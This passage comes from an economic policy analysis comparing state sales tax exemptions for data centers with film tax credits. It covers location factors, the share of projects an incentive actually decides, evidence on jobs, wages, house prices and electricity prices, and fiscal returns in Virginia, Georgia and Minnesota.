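Which factors matter most also depends on who is building. *Where the Cloud Rests* (Fang and Greenstein, 2025) compares colocation centers with those of the big cloud companies, using data from 2018 and 2019. Colocation owners accept higher land costs to build near their customers, because customers such as hospitals and trading firms can't tolerate delay. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one colocation center. Cloud companies build very large sites in a small number of less populated places. According to *Data center location decisions focus on cost and proximity, not job centers*, an article from Rice Business, Fang's school, tax incentives seem to matter less to cloud companies than construction costs, network connections and reliable, affordable power.

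Colocation owners therefore have less freedom to move for a tax break, though in a city near a state line they can still build on the cheaper side. A cloud company can serve customers from far away. Training AI models doesn't require quick responses to customers, so a company that does it can in principle build almost anywhere with enough power. Exemptions should influence these companies if they influence anyone. However, Fang and Greenstein's data predate the AI boom, so they don't cover the projects states now compete for.

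As Walczak argues, the sales tax may still determine which site a company picks from those that pass the other tests. Button notes, citing earlier research on business location, that companies often compare incentives only after choosing a few finalists.

### What the sales tax adds to the cost

How much the tax matters among finalists depends on its size. Over ten years, the owner of Walczak's model data center would spend nearly $2.2 billion on buildings and equipment, and the $145 million of sales tax is 6.7 percent of that spending. If power, staff and upkeep cost an illustrative $50 million more a year, the tax would be about 5.5 percent of the owner's total spending.

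The tax adds a larger percentage to the cost of AI centers because chips make up more of that cost. If the announced $10 billion for Meta's Louisiana center excludes chips, the tax on them would add 7.4 percent. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins 2026) gives a similar estimate, that repeals could raise costs by upwards of 7 percent.

A data center that draws a steady 30 megawatts uses about 263 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes its annual power bill by $2.6 million. The tax on Walczak's center averages $14.5 million a year. If that center drew 30 megawatts, a state without an exemption would need power more than five cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper to make up for the tax, which is a wide gap for industrial electricity. Power ranks first mostly because a site is no use at any price if it can't get enough power or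 has to wait years for it. Between two sites that both have enough power, the sales tax may well be a larger difference than the price of electricity.

The Tax Foundation compares the tax with profits, which are smaller than costs, so the tax looks bigger. It calculates that state and local taxes in California, the only state in its comparison that taxes the equipment, take 67 percent of a mature center's profit each year and almost four times that share in the first year. It concludes that Wyoming could not compete without its exemption, since companies can find a cool climate and cheap energy elsewhere. The first-year figure is exaggerated because it sets the tax on equipment that lasts for years against a single year's profit. But a 6 percent cost disadvantage is serious for a business that competes on price. It has not kept all data centers out of California, since Fang and Greenstein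 found colocation centers in every large metropolitan area, including those in California.

About 33 of the 45 states with a general sales tax now exempt data centers, so an exemption no longer sets a state apart. Pete Merin, who heads the Atlanta developer T5, called such programs "table stakes" in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* A state that dropped its exemption alone could still lose projects. A comparison of states with and without exemptions may therefore find a real effect that would vanish if every state dropped its exemption at once.

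### How many projects an incentive decides

The most widely cited estimate of how often incentives change companies' decisions comes from a 2018 review by the economist Timothy Bartik of the W.E. Upjohn Institute. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the review concluded that 75 to 98 percent of companies that receive incentives would have made the same choice without them. Incentives therefore change the decision in 2 to 25 percent of cases. If a state waives $10 million in tax per data center, each center it gains because of the waiver costs it $40 million at the 25 percent rate and $500 million at the 2 percent rate.

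Bartik's range covers business incentives in general, and the share could be higher for data centers. They depend less on local workers and customers than factories or offices do, and the sales tax accounts for much of the difference between sites. The Uptime Institute (2026), an industry research and certification body, calls tax incentives a key factor in where large operators build or expand. Georgia's reviewers put the share for data centers at 30 percent, a little above Bartik's range, and Virginia's reviewers assume 90 percent. Economists also disagree about incentives in general. Button cites studies that find moderate effects on business location, studies that find none, and three literature reviews that call the answer ambiguous.

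Virginia's 90 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. It implies that without the exemption, northern Virginia would keep only one in ten new data centers, despite having the country's densest fiber network and largest cluster of data centers. A share somewhat above Bartik's range is easier to believe, because it accounts for builders who are sensitive to cost while recognizing that others would stay for the fiber and power. Brookings finds that state incentives equal only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, which seems too little to decide many projects. The gap between that figure and the 5 to 7 percent above shows that the apparent size of an incentive depends heavily on what it is compared with.

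### What companies say and do

Developers say they will leave if states withdraw the exemptions. Raul Martynek, who heads the colocation company DataBank, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that if Georgia rejected incentives and stopped building power supply, "we'll go somewhere else." This is weak evidence, because a company that benefits from a tax break has a reason to say it is necessary. Martynek's warning also covered electricity as well as taxes.

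Giving up a tax break is stronger evidence, because it costs the company money. Microsoft announced in January that it would no longer seek local property tax breaks for its data centers. Fulton County's development authority had earlier granted Microsoft a $75 million break on a $1.8 billion center in Union City, Georgia, about 4 percent of the project's cost. In Minnesota, Google dropped its request for an $80 million tax break and won approval for a smaller project after protests had twice delayed the vote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. Both companies evidently valued local consent more than the local tax break. Neither example involves a state sales tax exemption, which is worth more and is much harder for a company to give up while its competitors keep theirs.

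The best test would be a state that ends its exemption while its neighbors keep theirs, and there have been several such cases in 2026. Ohio had suspended its tax break by early June (Seattle DJC, *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers*, 2026). Illinois followed within days, when its governor ordered officials to stop processing new agreements on July 1 (Miller, *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*, 2026). Both states are top destinations for data centers in the Midwest (Shea, *Data center tax breaks under fire in the Midwest*, 2026). As early as March, more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions, and opponents there pointed to signs that plenty of construction would go ahead anyway (Moore, *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, 2026).

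It is too early to tell whether they are right. *GOP rep* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that a Republican legislator in Illinois, asked whether the pause would drive investment away, said time would tell. Data centers take years to plan, so the ones going up this autumn were decided on before the pauses. Companies that already had agreements have little reason to move, and others may have hurried to sign before July 1, which would make the second half of the year look worse than it was. A company can also wait. *DeWine* (Donaldson, 2026) reported in August that Ohio's governor was leaving the question to the next governor, so a developer with a good site there might reasonably hold on to it until the election.

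Washington may provide clearer evidence sooner. Since July, owners of existing data centers there have had to pay sales tax on replacement servers, according to the Uptime Institute. They can't move the buildings, but they can send new equipment to another state and let the old centers run down. Because owners buy servers every year, any effect should appear in tax records well before the Midwestern pauses change construction patterns.

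### Where AI companies put their offices

AI companies' data centers are usually in different states from their offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs in Silicon Valley, but much of their computing happens elsewhere. OpenAI uses a very large data center in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon's complex in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs Anthropic's models. California's sales tax gives companies a reason to put their servers, but not their researchers, in another state.

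The main cost of an AI company's office is salaries, and companies pay to be where experienced people already live and change jobs. A state that wants these offices has to subsidize wages or research, as film incentives subsidize crews. The film industry's experience suggests that it is hard to win an industry this way. In Button's data, California had about 52 percent of the country's film production jobs and New York had another 17 percent. Other states attracted shoots, but the writers, directors and leading actors mostly traveled to the set and went home afterward.

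Amazon's search for a second headquarters, which began in 2017, suggests that the largest incentive doesn't necessarily decide where a technology company puts its offices. Button cites Amazon as an example of a company that weighed incentives only after choosing its finalists. It settled on northern Virginia, although Maryland and New Jersey had offered far larger packages. Virginia also subsidized the project, so the case doesn't show that incentives have no effect.

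Biotechnology resembles AI research more than film does, because both depend on a small number of highly trained people, and incentives have had more favorable results there. Button lists Moretti and Wilson's 2014 study of state biotech incentives among those that found meaningful effects. Generous enough support might therefore draw some AI researchers to a state. Wilson's earlier work on state research tax credits, which Button also cites, suggests that many of them would come from other states, because much of the research one state gained was lost by others.

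## What happens to local jobs, wages and prices

States defend film credits and data center exemptions mainly as ways to create jobs. Economists have studied film credits for more than a decade and found that they create few. Research on the causal effects of data centers dates only from 2025, and its estimates range from no net jobs to several thousand per county. The lower estimates are more plausible. Some of the same studies find that data centers raise house prices and, in some places, electricity prices.

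### Film jobs

Button found at most 146 more film jobs in the average adopting state. Thom (2019), in *Do State Corporate Tax Incentives Create Jobs?*, examined programs in more than thirty states and mostly found no statistically significant effect on employment. Incentives in other countries did not affect American film employment either.

California, which had the most film jobs to lose, introduced its own credit in 2009, after other states had spent years drawing productions away. It budgeted $100 million a year for the credit, and a 2014 law raised that to $330 million. *Time to Yell “Cut?”* (Thom 2018) uses state employment records from 1991 to 2016 to test whether the credit brought jobs back. No other state was a fair comparison, so Thom compared California with its own past. Using an interrupted time series, Thom projected the pattern from before 2009 forward and checked whether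 employment departed from it. The analysis also accounts for national employment and for annual film incentive spending by other states, the federal government, Britain and Canada.

Thom found no significant effect in any of three employment categories. Film employment in California mostly followed the national job market. Other states' incentives had no measurable effect on it, even though spending on them grew from $700,000 in 1998 to about $1.6 billion in 2016. If that is right, California's credit was meant to prevent losses that don't appear in the employment data.

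The study has only 26 yearly observations, seven of them from after the credit began, and film employment swings sharply from year to year. California had strong gains in 2016, then the largest one-year drops on record in 2017. Swings this large could hide a few thousand jobs created by the credit. Thom's result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one.

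If film programs did create a few jobs, those jobs were expensive. The programs cost $1.5 billion in fiscal 2010, an average of $37.5 million for each of the 40 or so programs. If each program created 146 jobs, a job cost about $257,000 a year. With 314 jobs, the top of Button's margin of error, it cost about $119,000. A few large programs account for much of the spending, so a typical small program cost less than the average, but it probably also created fewer jobs.

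The best counterexample is Georgia, where an uncapped credit has helped fill large studios around Atlanta with films and series. An average across thirty states can't rule out a success in one of them. But a successful film industry can cost the state a lot per job, even on generous assumptions. Suppose no production would have come without a 30 percent credit, and half of all spending goes to local workers who earn $75,000 for a year of full-time work. Each year of work then requires $150,000 of spending and costs the state $45,000. If half the productions would have come anyway, each added year of work costs $90,000. The state pays again the next year, because the job depends on the next production. A self-sustaining industry would keep most of its work after the credit ended, but Georgia has never ended its credit.

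### Data center jobs in Texas

Industry estimates of data center jobs are very large. The consulting firm PwC estimated that data centers directly employed 603,000 people in 2023 and supported 4.7 million jobs in total. Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, points out that PwC counted everyone in the industry category "Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services". PwC's top three states for data center jobs were California, Texas and Florida, which are also the three most populous states. Virginia, which has the most data center capacity, came ninth.

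To measure what a data center adds to a county, researchers need to know when it opened. Texas provides this record by publishing a list of the centers that qualify for its exemption. *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by Hicks, an economist at Ball State University in Indiana, matches that list to quarterly employment in the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024 and uses a difference-in-differences comparison.

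The only clear gain was in nonresidential building construction, where each data center opening added about 195 jobs. The estimated gain in data processing was 153 jobs per center, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the whole information sector, which also includes telecommunications, publishing and broadcasting, was slightly negative. Hicks could not draw conclusions about total construction employment because the host counties were already on a different trend from the comparison counties before the centers arrived.

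Hicks concludes that data center jobs replace other jobs in the same sector. Since 2010, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs nationally, while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000. He suspects that some of the same people are doing similar work under a new industry code.

This explanation is plausible, but the Texas numbers don't establish it. The information sector in a large county can employ tens of thousands of people, so 150 additional jobs would be undetectable among its ordinary ups and downs even if other companies cut none. Hicks also did not test for effects on neighboring counties, though he argues they are unlikely if the host county gains nothing. A newer study by Hicks and colleagues, summarized in Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers*, again found a small, temporary rise in construction employment and little lasting demand for workers.

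### Built and canceled projects

Counties that attract data centers were often growing already, so comparing them with ordinary counties overstates the centers' effect. In a Brookings brief, the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright instead compare them with counties where developers announced a data center and then canceled it. If employment grows 10 percent in a county that gets its data center and 8 percent in one whose center was canceled, this method attributes 2 percentage points of growth to the center, since both counties had what developers look for. Comparing the first county with an average American county that grew 3 percent would attribute 7 points to the center.

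Bahar and Wright studied about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects, using employment data from 2003 to 2024. In places that got their first large data center, data processing employment rose 56 percent over the next decade. Because the industry is small in most places, this comes to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Hicks's estimate of 153 is in the middle of that range, so the two studies differ more on whether the gain is real than on its size. Telecommunications employment rose 43 percent, with the gains in counties that host hyperscale centers. Wages did not change.

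The 52 canceled projects are a small group, and developers don't cancel at random. If some pulled out because the local economy was weakening, the places that got data centers would look better by comparison. Cancellations over power shortages or residents' protests would be less of a problem, unless those are also related to the area's growth.

These results replace much larger ones from a May draft of Bahar and Wright (2026), *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*. The draft used about 770 facilities and compared each host county with a weighted combination of counties that never received a large center. It estimated that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county, including about 500 in the information sector, and that wages rose by about 3 percent. Bahar and Wright have since withdrawn those figures, but the figures still circulate,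 for instance in an excerpt in the trade magazine Site Selection. Even in that excerpt, Bahar and Wright called the information-sector estimate the least settled of their findings.

The incentives are poorly matched to these gains. Bahar and Wright estimate that the incentives equal 62 percent of investment in colocation counties, where the telecommunications gains don't appear, but only 2 percent in hyperscale counties. The 62 percent is hard to interpret because a sales tax exemption saves an owner well under a tenth of what it spends. The figure probably includes tax breaks on equipment that tenants buy, or leaves out some of the investment. It still suggests that subsidies are more likely to influence colocation projects than hyperscale ones.

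### Using growth abroad to predict growth at home

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, a shift-share design, to separate the effect of data centers from the advantages of the places that attract them. The design predicts the growth of each county's data center business from a "share" and a "shift". The share is a trait the county had long before the boom, such as being close to a major fiber line. The shift is the growth of data centers in other countries, which no American county could have caused.

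Suppose one county is 5 miles from a major fiber junction and another is 100 miles away. When data centers boom in China, the same technology is spreading in the United States, so the design predicts more data center growth in the nearer county. The researchers then check whether counties with more predicted growth also gained more jobs. They ignore growth that the prediction doesn't explain, such as data centers that came because a county was thriving.

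The May version measures data center activity by revenue and follows counties from 1995 to 2020. When a county's cumulative data center revenue rose by a factor of about 2.7, total employment rose 3.9 percent, data processing employment 29 percent and the number of business establishments 6.2 percent. The effect on construction employment was more than eight times as large through 2005 as through 2020, which fits a burst of building that later fades.

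This method measures the effect of data centers only if the old traits affected later growth through data centers and in no other way. The May version used two traits, closeness to a fiber junction and the county's share of the country's urban college graduates in 1980. Most of the predictive power came from the graduate share, for which that assumption is much harder to defend. Counties with many graduates in 1980 were mostly big cities, which also gained from software, finance and medicine after 1995. When the researchers compared counties only within the same state, the employment gain fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The gains in data processing and business establishments remained.

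In a later revision, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both traits with terrain that made long-distance cable routes cheap to build, and with access points where a data center can join the fiber network. This is a better choice, and the new prediction does not systematically track how counties were doing before data centers expanded. The revision still finds gains in employment, construction and establishments. It also finds a gain in payroll, which had not risen reliably in the earlier version.

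### Why the estimates differ

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compares counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that have none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years. Over the longer term, employment rose by about 3.5 percent, business establishments by 4.7 percent, and building permits by 16.1 percent.

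| Study | Places and years | Comparison | Gain in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Texas counties, 2000–2024 | Texas counties without a new center | About 195 in building construction per center, no clear net gain in information |
| Bahar and Wright for Brookings | US labor markets, 2003–2024 | Places where developers canceled a center | 56% in data processing, or roughly 100–200 jobs |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | US counties, 1995–2020 | Counties with less predicted growth | 3.9% of all jobs for each 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue |
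| Yue and Zeng | US counties with a first center | Similar counties without one | About 3.5% of all jobs |

The lower two rows show gains in total employment that are hard to reconcile with the number of people data centers employ. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5 percent gain is 3,500 jobs. A hyperscale campus typically has only 50 to 200 operations staff, according to Bahar and Wright's May draft. The draft also cites earlier research that each new job in an industry serving customers elsewhere supports about 1.6 more local jobs, or about 2.5 in high technology. At the higher ratio, a campus with 200 staff would account for 700 jobs, including its own staff, so a gain of 3,500 would require five such campuses.

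Some counties do have that many data centers. Yue and Zeng found larger gains where several more followed the first within five years, and their estimate includes the effects of those later centers. Builders and suppliers add jobs too. But a county that attracts several data centers is probably also attracting other employers, and a comparison with counties that merely look similar would count some of the growth from those employers as an effect of the data centers. The comparison with canceled projects addresses this problem most directly, and it shows much smaller gains.

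Hicks found larger employment effects in Texas counties that got their data centers around 2013 to 2015 than in those that got them later. This could be because the later centers had less time to show an effect, or because companies now need fewer workers to install one. None of the studies has much data on the huge AI campuses that states are competing for now, which cost many times as much as older centers. These campuses probably create fewer jobs per dollar, because the number of permanent staff grows far more slowly than the investment.

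The studies agree more closely on pay. In the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' paper, total wages in a county rose by 5.9 percent, but so did the number of tax returns, so wages per return were flat. This fits Bahar and Wright's finding of no wage gain. Yue and Zeng found that wages rose by 5 percent, but if that figure refers to total pay, individual workers gained little, because employment also rose by 3.5 percent.

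### Cities and rural counties

Yue and Zeng find that nearly all the gains go to metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. In less populous counties, the effects on both were negligible, though unemployment fell slightly in rural counties. Georgia Tech's account of the research, *The economic impact of data centers*, explains that a center in a city can hire local contractors, engineers and suppliers, and its staff spend their pay in local shops. A rural center has a small permanent staff and brings in many specialists from outside the county.

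*What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, a May note by Bahar and Wright, maps job postings by other technology companies around hyperscale sites and shows the same contrast. Loudoun County in northern Virginia had the densest cluster of postings. There were almost none around Prineville, Oregon, and Quincy, Washington, though each has 12 hyperscale facilities within 25 kilometers. This note also relies partly on Bahar and Wright's withdrawn estimates.

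Quincy still benefited from its data centers. One operator, Sabey, employs 250 people on its campus there and pays entry-level technicians without a college degree about $60,000 a year. The town also has a new high school, library and city hall. But these benefits come from the centers' own payrolls and taxes rather than from a growing local technology industry. Rural places that subsidize data centers, as Washington's did from 2010, should therefore expect few jobs beyond those in the data centers themselves. Film incentives similarly did little for states without a sizable film industry.

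### House prices

Data centers probably raise house prices, but estimates vary. Bahar and Wright find an increase of 2 to 5 percent. In the May version of Alvarez and colleagues' study, a 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue added 18 percentage points to a county's house price growth between 1995 and 2020. Prices in the average county rose 109 percent over those years, so the extra 18 points would leave them about 8 percent higher than otherwise. Comparing counties only within the same state reduces this to between 6 and 7 percent.

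A 3 percent increase in house prices is worth $9,000 to a family that owns a $300,000 house. If rents rose by the same proportion, a family renting at $1,500 a month would pay $45 more each month, with no raise to cover it if wages stayed flat. Higher house prices also make it harder for local renters to buy.

### Electricity prices

A data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity rates. Utilities recover the large fixed costs of power plants and lines through their rates. If a utility has spare capacity, a data center that buys a lot of power spreads those costs over more kilowatt-hours, and everyone's average rate can fall. If the utility has to build expensive new plants and lines to serve the center, average rates can rise.

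Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that rates fell. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electric utilities. The study uses state average prices from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centers appear to lower prices. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each state's data center growth from the length of interstate highway planned for it in 1947. Fiber lines tend to follow the highways, and a 1947 plan can't have responded to today's electricity prices.

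The paper's preferred estimate is that 10 percent more data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. The paper calculates from this that data centers lowered the average customer's rate by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, but the estimate covers the whole decade. A separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large and implies a fall of less than 3 percent. Ordinary regressions without the highway data found an effect close to zero, as did a test of year-to-year changes. The evidence that data centers did not raise average state rates before 2025 is fairly strong, but the evidence that they lowered rates is weaker.

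Yue and Zeng find the opposite. Where a utility's service area was small enough to isolate the effect, retail electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened. In a county with 40,000 households that each pay $150 a month, that increase would cost residents $3.6 million a year. Both findings can be true. A single data center can be a very large customer for a small utility, and a few thousand households may have to share the cost of new equipment, but the same center would have little effect on a state average.

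Alvarez and colleagues also find higher electricity prices, and their May estimate may be larger than it looks. If it is a percentage change, as the paper's method suggests, prices rise by about 0.9 percent for each 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue. But the paper gives the average change in electricity prices from 1995 to 2020 as 0.038, or 3.8 percent on that reading, when the national average price rose by more than half. In dollars, 0.038 would be close to the actual increase of about 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The paper's figures therefore appear to be in dollars, which would make the estimated effect about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or nearly a tenth of the 2020 price.

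The increase almost vanished in comparisons of counties within the same state. Data centers may still have had an effect that these comparisons missed. A large utility usually charges the same rates across many counties, so when prices rise in the host county, they rise equally next door. In the revised version, electricity prices rise only some years after the centers arrive, and withdrawals from public water supplies also rise.

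The most serious increases may have come after most of these data end. In the PJM grid region, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, the Brookings brief reports that power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centers. That is about $8 billion, or more than $120 per person, although businesses pay part of it. Customers began paying the higher costs in mid-2025, after the period Watten and colleagues studied. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, or utilities building for data centers that never arrive, could reverse their result.

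States can protect other customers by making data centers pay for the equipment they need. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts for very large users. A center that covers its own power and water infrastructure, pays its full property taxes and shields its neighbors from noise could leave residents much better off, Hicks told the news site Straight Arrow in *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. But a state can only impose such requirements on centers within its borders. If a neighboring state on the same grid attracts a large data center, the first state's residents may pay more for power and get none of the jobs. Film shoots don't impose a comparable cost on neighboring states.

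## Whether the state gets its money back

A film tax credit almost never brings in enough tax to cover its cost. A data center sales tax exemption can, because a state loses no sales tax on a center that would otherwise have been built elsewhere. But the exemption covers its cost only if most of the projects that use it would have gone elsewhere without it, and the most detailed recent estimates, for Georgia and Minnesota, put that share at 30 percent or less. Counties do much better than states because they collect property tax on the buildings and servers, while the state gives up most of the sales tax.

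### Why the two subsidies need different arithmetic

Let *b* be the but-for share. Let *T* be all the other taxes that the subsidized projects generate, such as income tax on builders' wages. Call the cost of a film credit *C* and the sales tax waived for data centers *E*. Simple bookkeeping, rather than any state's official method, then gives the state's gain or loss:

*film credit: b × T − C*

*data center exemption: b × T − (1 − b) × E*

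Both formulas start with *b × T* because the state would have collected the rest of *T* anyway. Their costs differ because a state pays the film credit to every production that qualifies, including those that came for the credit, so it loses all of *C*. With an exemption, the state loses sales tax only on the centers that would have come regardless.

Suppose each subsidy is worth $100 million and the projects generate $40 million in other taxes.

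| But-for share | Film credit | Data center exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$88 million | −$58 million |
| 71% | −$71 million | about zero |
| 90% | −$64 million | +$26 million |
| 100% | −$60 million | +$40 million |

At 30 percent, the exemption brings in $12 million in other taxes and costs $70 million in sales tax the state would have collected, for a loss of $58 million. At 90 percent, it brings in $36 million and costs $10 million, for a gain of $26 million. It breaks even when *b* equals *E* divided by the sum of *E* and *T*, which is 100/140, or about 71 percent. The film credit loses money at every share, and could break even only if the productions paid more in other taxes than they received in credits.

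The formulas leave out the cost of roads and schools for new workers, and any jobs the state might have created by spending the forgone revenue on something else. They count local property tax only if *T* includes local revenue. The second formula also assumes that companies that would have come anyway would have bought as much equipment with the tax as without it. If some would have bought less, the state lost less than the formula implies.

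### What film credits return

For a 25 percent credit to pay for itself, a state would have to collect 25 cents of tax on every dollar a production spends there. States collect far less. If each dollar of spending leads to $1.50 of local income and the state collects 6 cents per dollar of income, it gets 9 cents, or 36 cents for each dollar of credit, even if every production came because of the credit.

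Button's estimates suggest that the incentives attracted few of these productions. In his better television data, states had 37.7 percent more series after they adopted incentives. A state that would have had 100 series therefore had about 138, and the 38 extra ones were 27 percent of the total. If only that share came because of the incentives, the 36-cent return falls to about 10 cents. For feature films, Button's 5.4 percent increase implies a share of about 5 percent and a return of 2 cents. Mid-sized studios responded more strongly in the study by Owens and Rennhoff, so a credit that went mainly to them would return more.

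State evaluations have found somewhat higher returns. A 2023 evaluation for Georgia's state auditor estimated that the film credit returned about 19 cents of state revenue per dollar. Consultants for New York's tax department estimated about 31 cents for that state's credit the same year. On the illustrative figures above, returns that high would require a but-for share of roughly 50 to 85 percent. Even at those returns, both states lose more than two thirds of what they spend.

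A state that pays a smaller subsidy has less to recover. Virginia's main film grant, the Governor's Motion Picture Opportunity Fund, awarded $52.6 million to 44 productions from fiscal 2014 to 2023, according to *Economic Development Incentives 2024* (2024) by JLARC, the legislature's audit commission. The 39 that had finished spent $493 million, so the state paid roughly 11 cents per dollar of spending. If the grant brought in every production and 9 cents of each dollar spent came back in tax, the state would recover over 80 percent of the grant. But an 11 percent grant is less likely than a 25 percent credit to change a producer's mind, so a smaller share of the productions it funds are likely to have come because of it.

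### Virginia's 90 percent

JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), the most influential official estimate for data centers, put the exemption's return at 72 cents of state revenue per dollar of waived tax. From fiscal 2010 to 2017, the state waived an average of $52.2 million a year and got back an estimated $37.7 million. University of Virginia economists did the analysis and assumed that the exemption caused 90 percent of the activity at the exempted centers.

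They took the 90 percent from a scale devised by Timothy Bartik, which compares an incentive with a business's operating costs over 20 years and attributes a larger share of the activity to a larger incentive. They calculated that the exemption equaled 21 percent of operating costs, which on this scale could account for up to 90 percent of the activity. Bartik's general review found much lower shares.

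That 21 percent is hard to accept as a measure of how much the exemption matters. Virginia's sales tax is about 6 percent, so waiving it can't save a company 21 percent of its costs if those costs include the equipment. The calculation must leave out most of what data centers spend on servers. The sales tax is about 5 to 7 percent of an owner's total spending, which would imply a share of 20 to 30 percent if Bartik's scale were roughly proportional. This comparison is too harsh if the scale is meant for a narrower measure of cost, as it may be. But JLARC itself warned that the method ignores every other reason for choosing a site.

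Some evidence points to a high share. All the data center representatives JLARC consulted said the exemption tipped the balance between sites with similar costs. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) also points out that only two of the main American data center markets, those in California and northern New Jersey, lack an exemption, and that both are small for markets next to Silicon Valley and New York City. This suggests that the tax matters, but power and land are also expensive in both places, so the comparison can't isolate the tax's effect.

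If the 90 percent is right, the 72 cents understates what Virginia gained. The calculation counts the whole $52.2 million as a cost, but under that assumption nine tenths of the equipment would never have come to Virginia without the exemption. The state therefore lost only about $5 million in sales tax and collected $37.7 million in other taxes, for a gain of about $32 million a year. If only 30 percent of the equipment depended on the exemption, the other taxes fall to about $13 million and the lost sales tax rises to $37 million, for a loss of $24 million. Whether a return of 72 cents on the dollar is a loss depends on this share, which the headline figure leaves out.

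By 2024 the commission's estimate had fallen to 48 cents per dollar, compared with 41 cents for the average Virginia incentive. Its later figure of 22 cents covers the five years to June 2025. The 48-cent estimate appears to rest on a very high but-for share, because the Virginia Department of Taxation says a more recent commission analysis used a share as high as 100 percent.

Estimated jobs per $1 million of waived tax also fell between the two reports, from 155 to 84. Better records probably explain much of the decline. In 2019, JLARC noted that some companies reported investment only up to the minimum needed to qualify, and fuller reporting has since raised the estimates of waived tax. Most of the exempt equipment adds little to the state's economy because it comes from out-of-state sellers. Computers and other equipment account for about 68 percent of data center investment, and construction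 for only about 20 percent.

### Georgia's and Minnesota's lower shares

Georgia's two evaluations show how far the share can move the result. The 2022 review borrowed Virginia's 90 percent. It projected that the state would forgo $50.2 million in 2025 and collect $14.8 million in additional taxes, or 29 cents per dollar. In 2025, Justice and Shepherd estimated that the state would forgo $474.2 million that year, more than nine times as much, and collect $41.5 million, or 9 cents per dollar. (The state auditor's summary of their study prints a fiscal return of 4 percent, but its own figures work out to 9.)

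The two evaluations have similar results before the but-for share is applied. Data centers generate 33 cents of other taxes per dollar exempted in the first and 29 cents in the second. Nearly all of the difference in the return therefore comes from lowering the share from 90 to 30 percent.

Justice and Shepherd got their 30 percent from a regression like Button's, with controls for electricity rates, wages and the supply of workers. They had a list of all the country's data centers but not their payrolls, so they estimated employment from floor space, using the number of staff per square foot in Georgia's applications. The regression therefore measures building size more than jobs, though size is arguably the better measure of what the exemption is meant to attract.

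The regression may still miss something, as Button's first television estimates did. If data centers were already spreading to Atlanta because northern Virginia was running out of land and power, some of that growth could look like an effect of the exemption, and the true share would be lower than 30 percent. The regression may also understate what Georgia would lose by ending its exemption, because once most states have one, the data contain few examples of a state without one.

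Minnesota's exemption dates from 2011, so there is more history to study. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, used a similar model for the state's Legislative Budget Office and found that the share fell from 50 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2024. They attribute the decline to neighboring states adopting exemptions or relaxing the conditions on existing ones.

Minnesota's additional revenue from construction peaked at $22.6 million in 2013 and had dropped to zero by 2022. The state still waived $98.3 million in tax that year, because companies kept claiming the exemption after the building boom ended. From 2013 to 2024 the state waived about $1.05 billion and recovered about $177 million, or 17 cents per dollar waived. Georgia's and Virginia's estimates come from years of rapid construction, when tax revenue from builders is highest, so those states may see a similar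 decline when building slows.

Counting only the sales tax that each state would actually have collected changes the results as follows.

| Evaluation | Published return per dollar | But-for share | Gain or loss per dollar, counting only tax lost | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLARC, 2019 | 72 cents | 90% | +62 cents | 56% |
| JLARC, 2024 | 48 cents | 90%, presumed | +38 cents | 65% |
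| Georgia's 2022 review, for 2025 | 29 cents | 90% | +19 cents | 75% |
| Justice and Shepherd, Georgia, 2025 | 9 cents | 30% | −61 cents | 77% |
| Justice and Shepherd, Minnesota, 2024 | 21 cents | 24% | −55 cents | 53% |

Georgia's official loss for 2025 is $432.6 million, which is the entire exemption minus the additional taxes. But if the exemption decided 30 percent of the projects, the state would have collected sales tax on only 70 percent of the equipment without it, and the loss would be about $290 million. To break even on state revenue alone, an exemption in any of these states would have to decide more than half of the projects.

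A study's sponsor can also affect the but-for share the study uses. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation paid for a 2025 study that, according to Justice and Shepherd, found a return of $2.10 in state and local taxes per dollar of incentives. The study estimated that data centers generated $5.2 billion in taxes from 2017 to 2024 and that the incentives produced a net gain of $2.7 billion. Those figures are consistent only if the study credited the incentives with all the taxes the industry paid, a but-for share of 100 percent.

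### What each job costs

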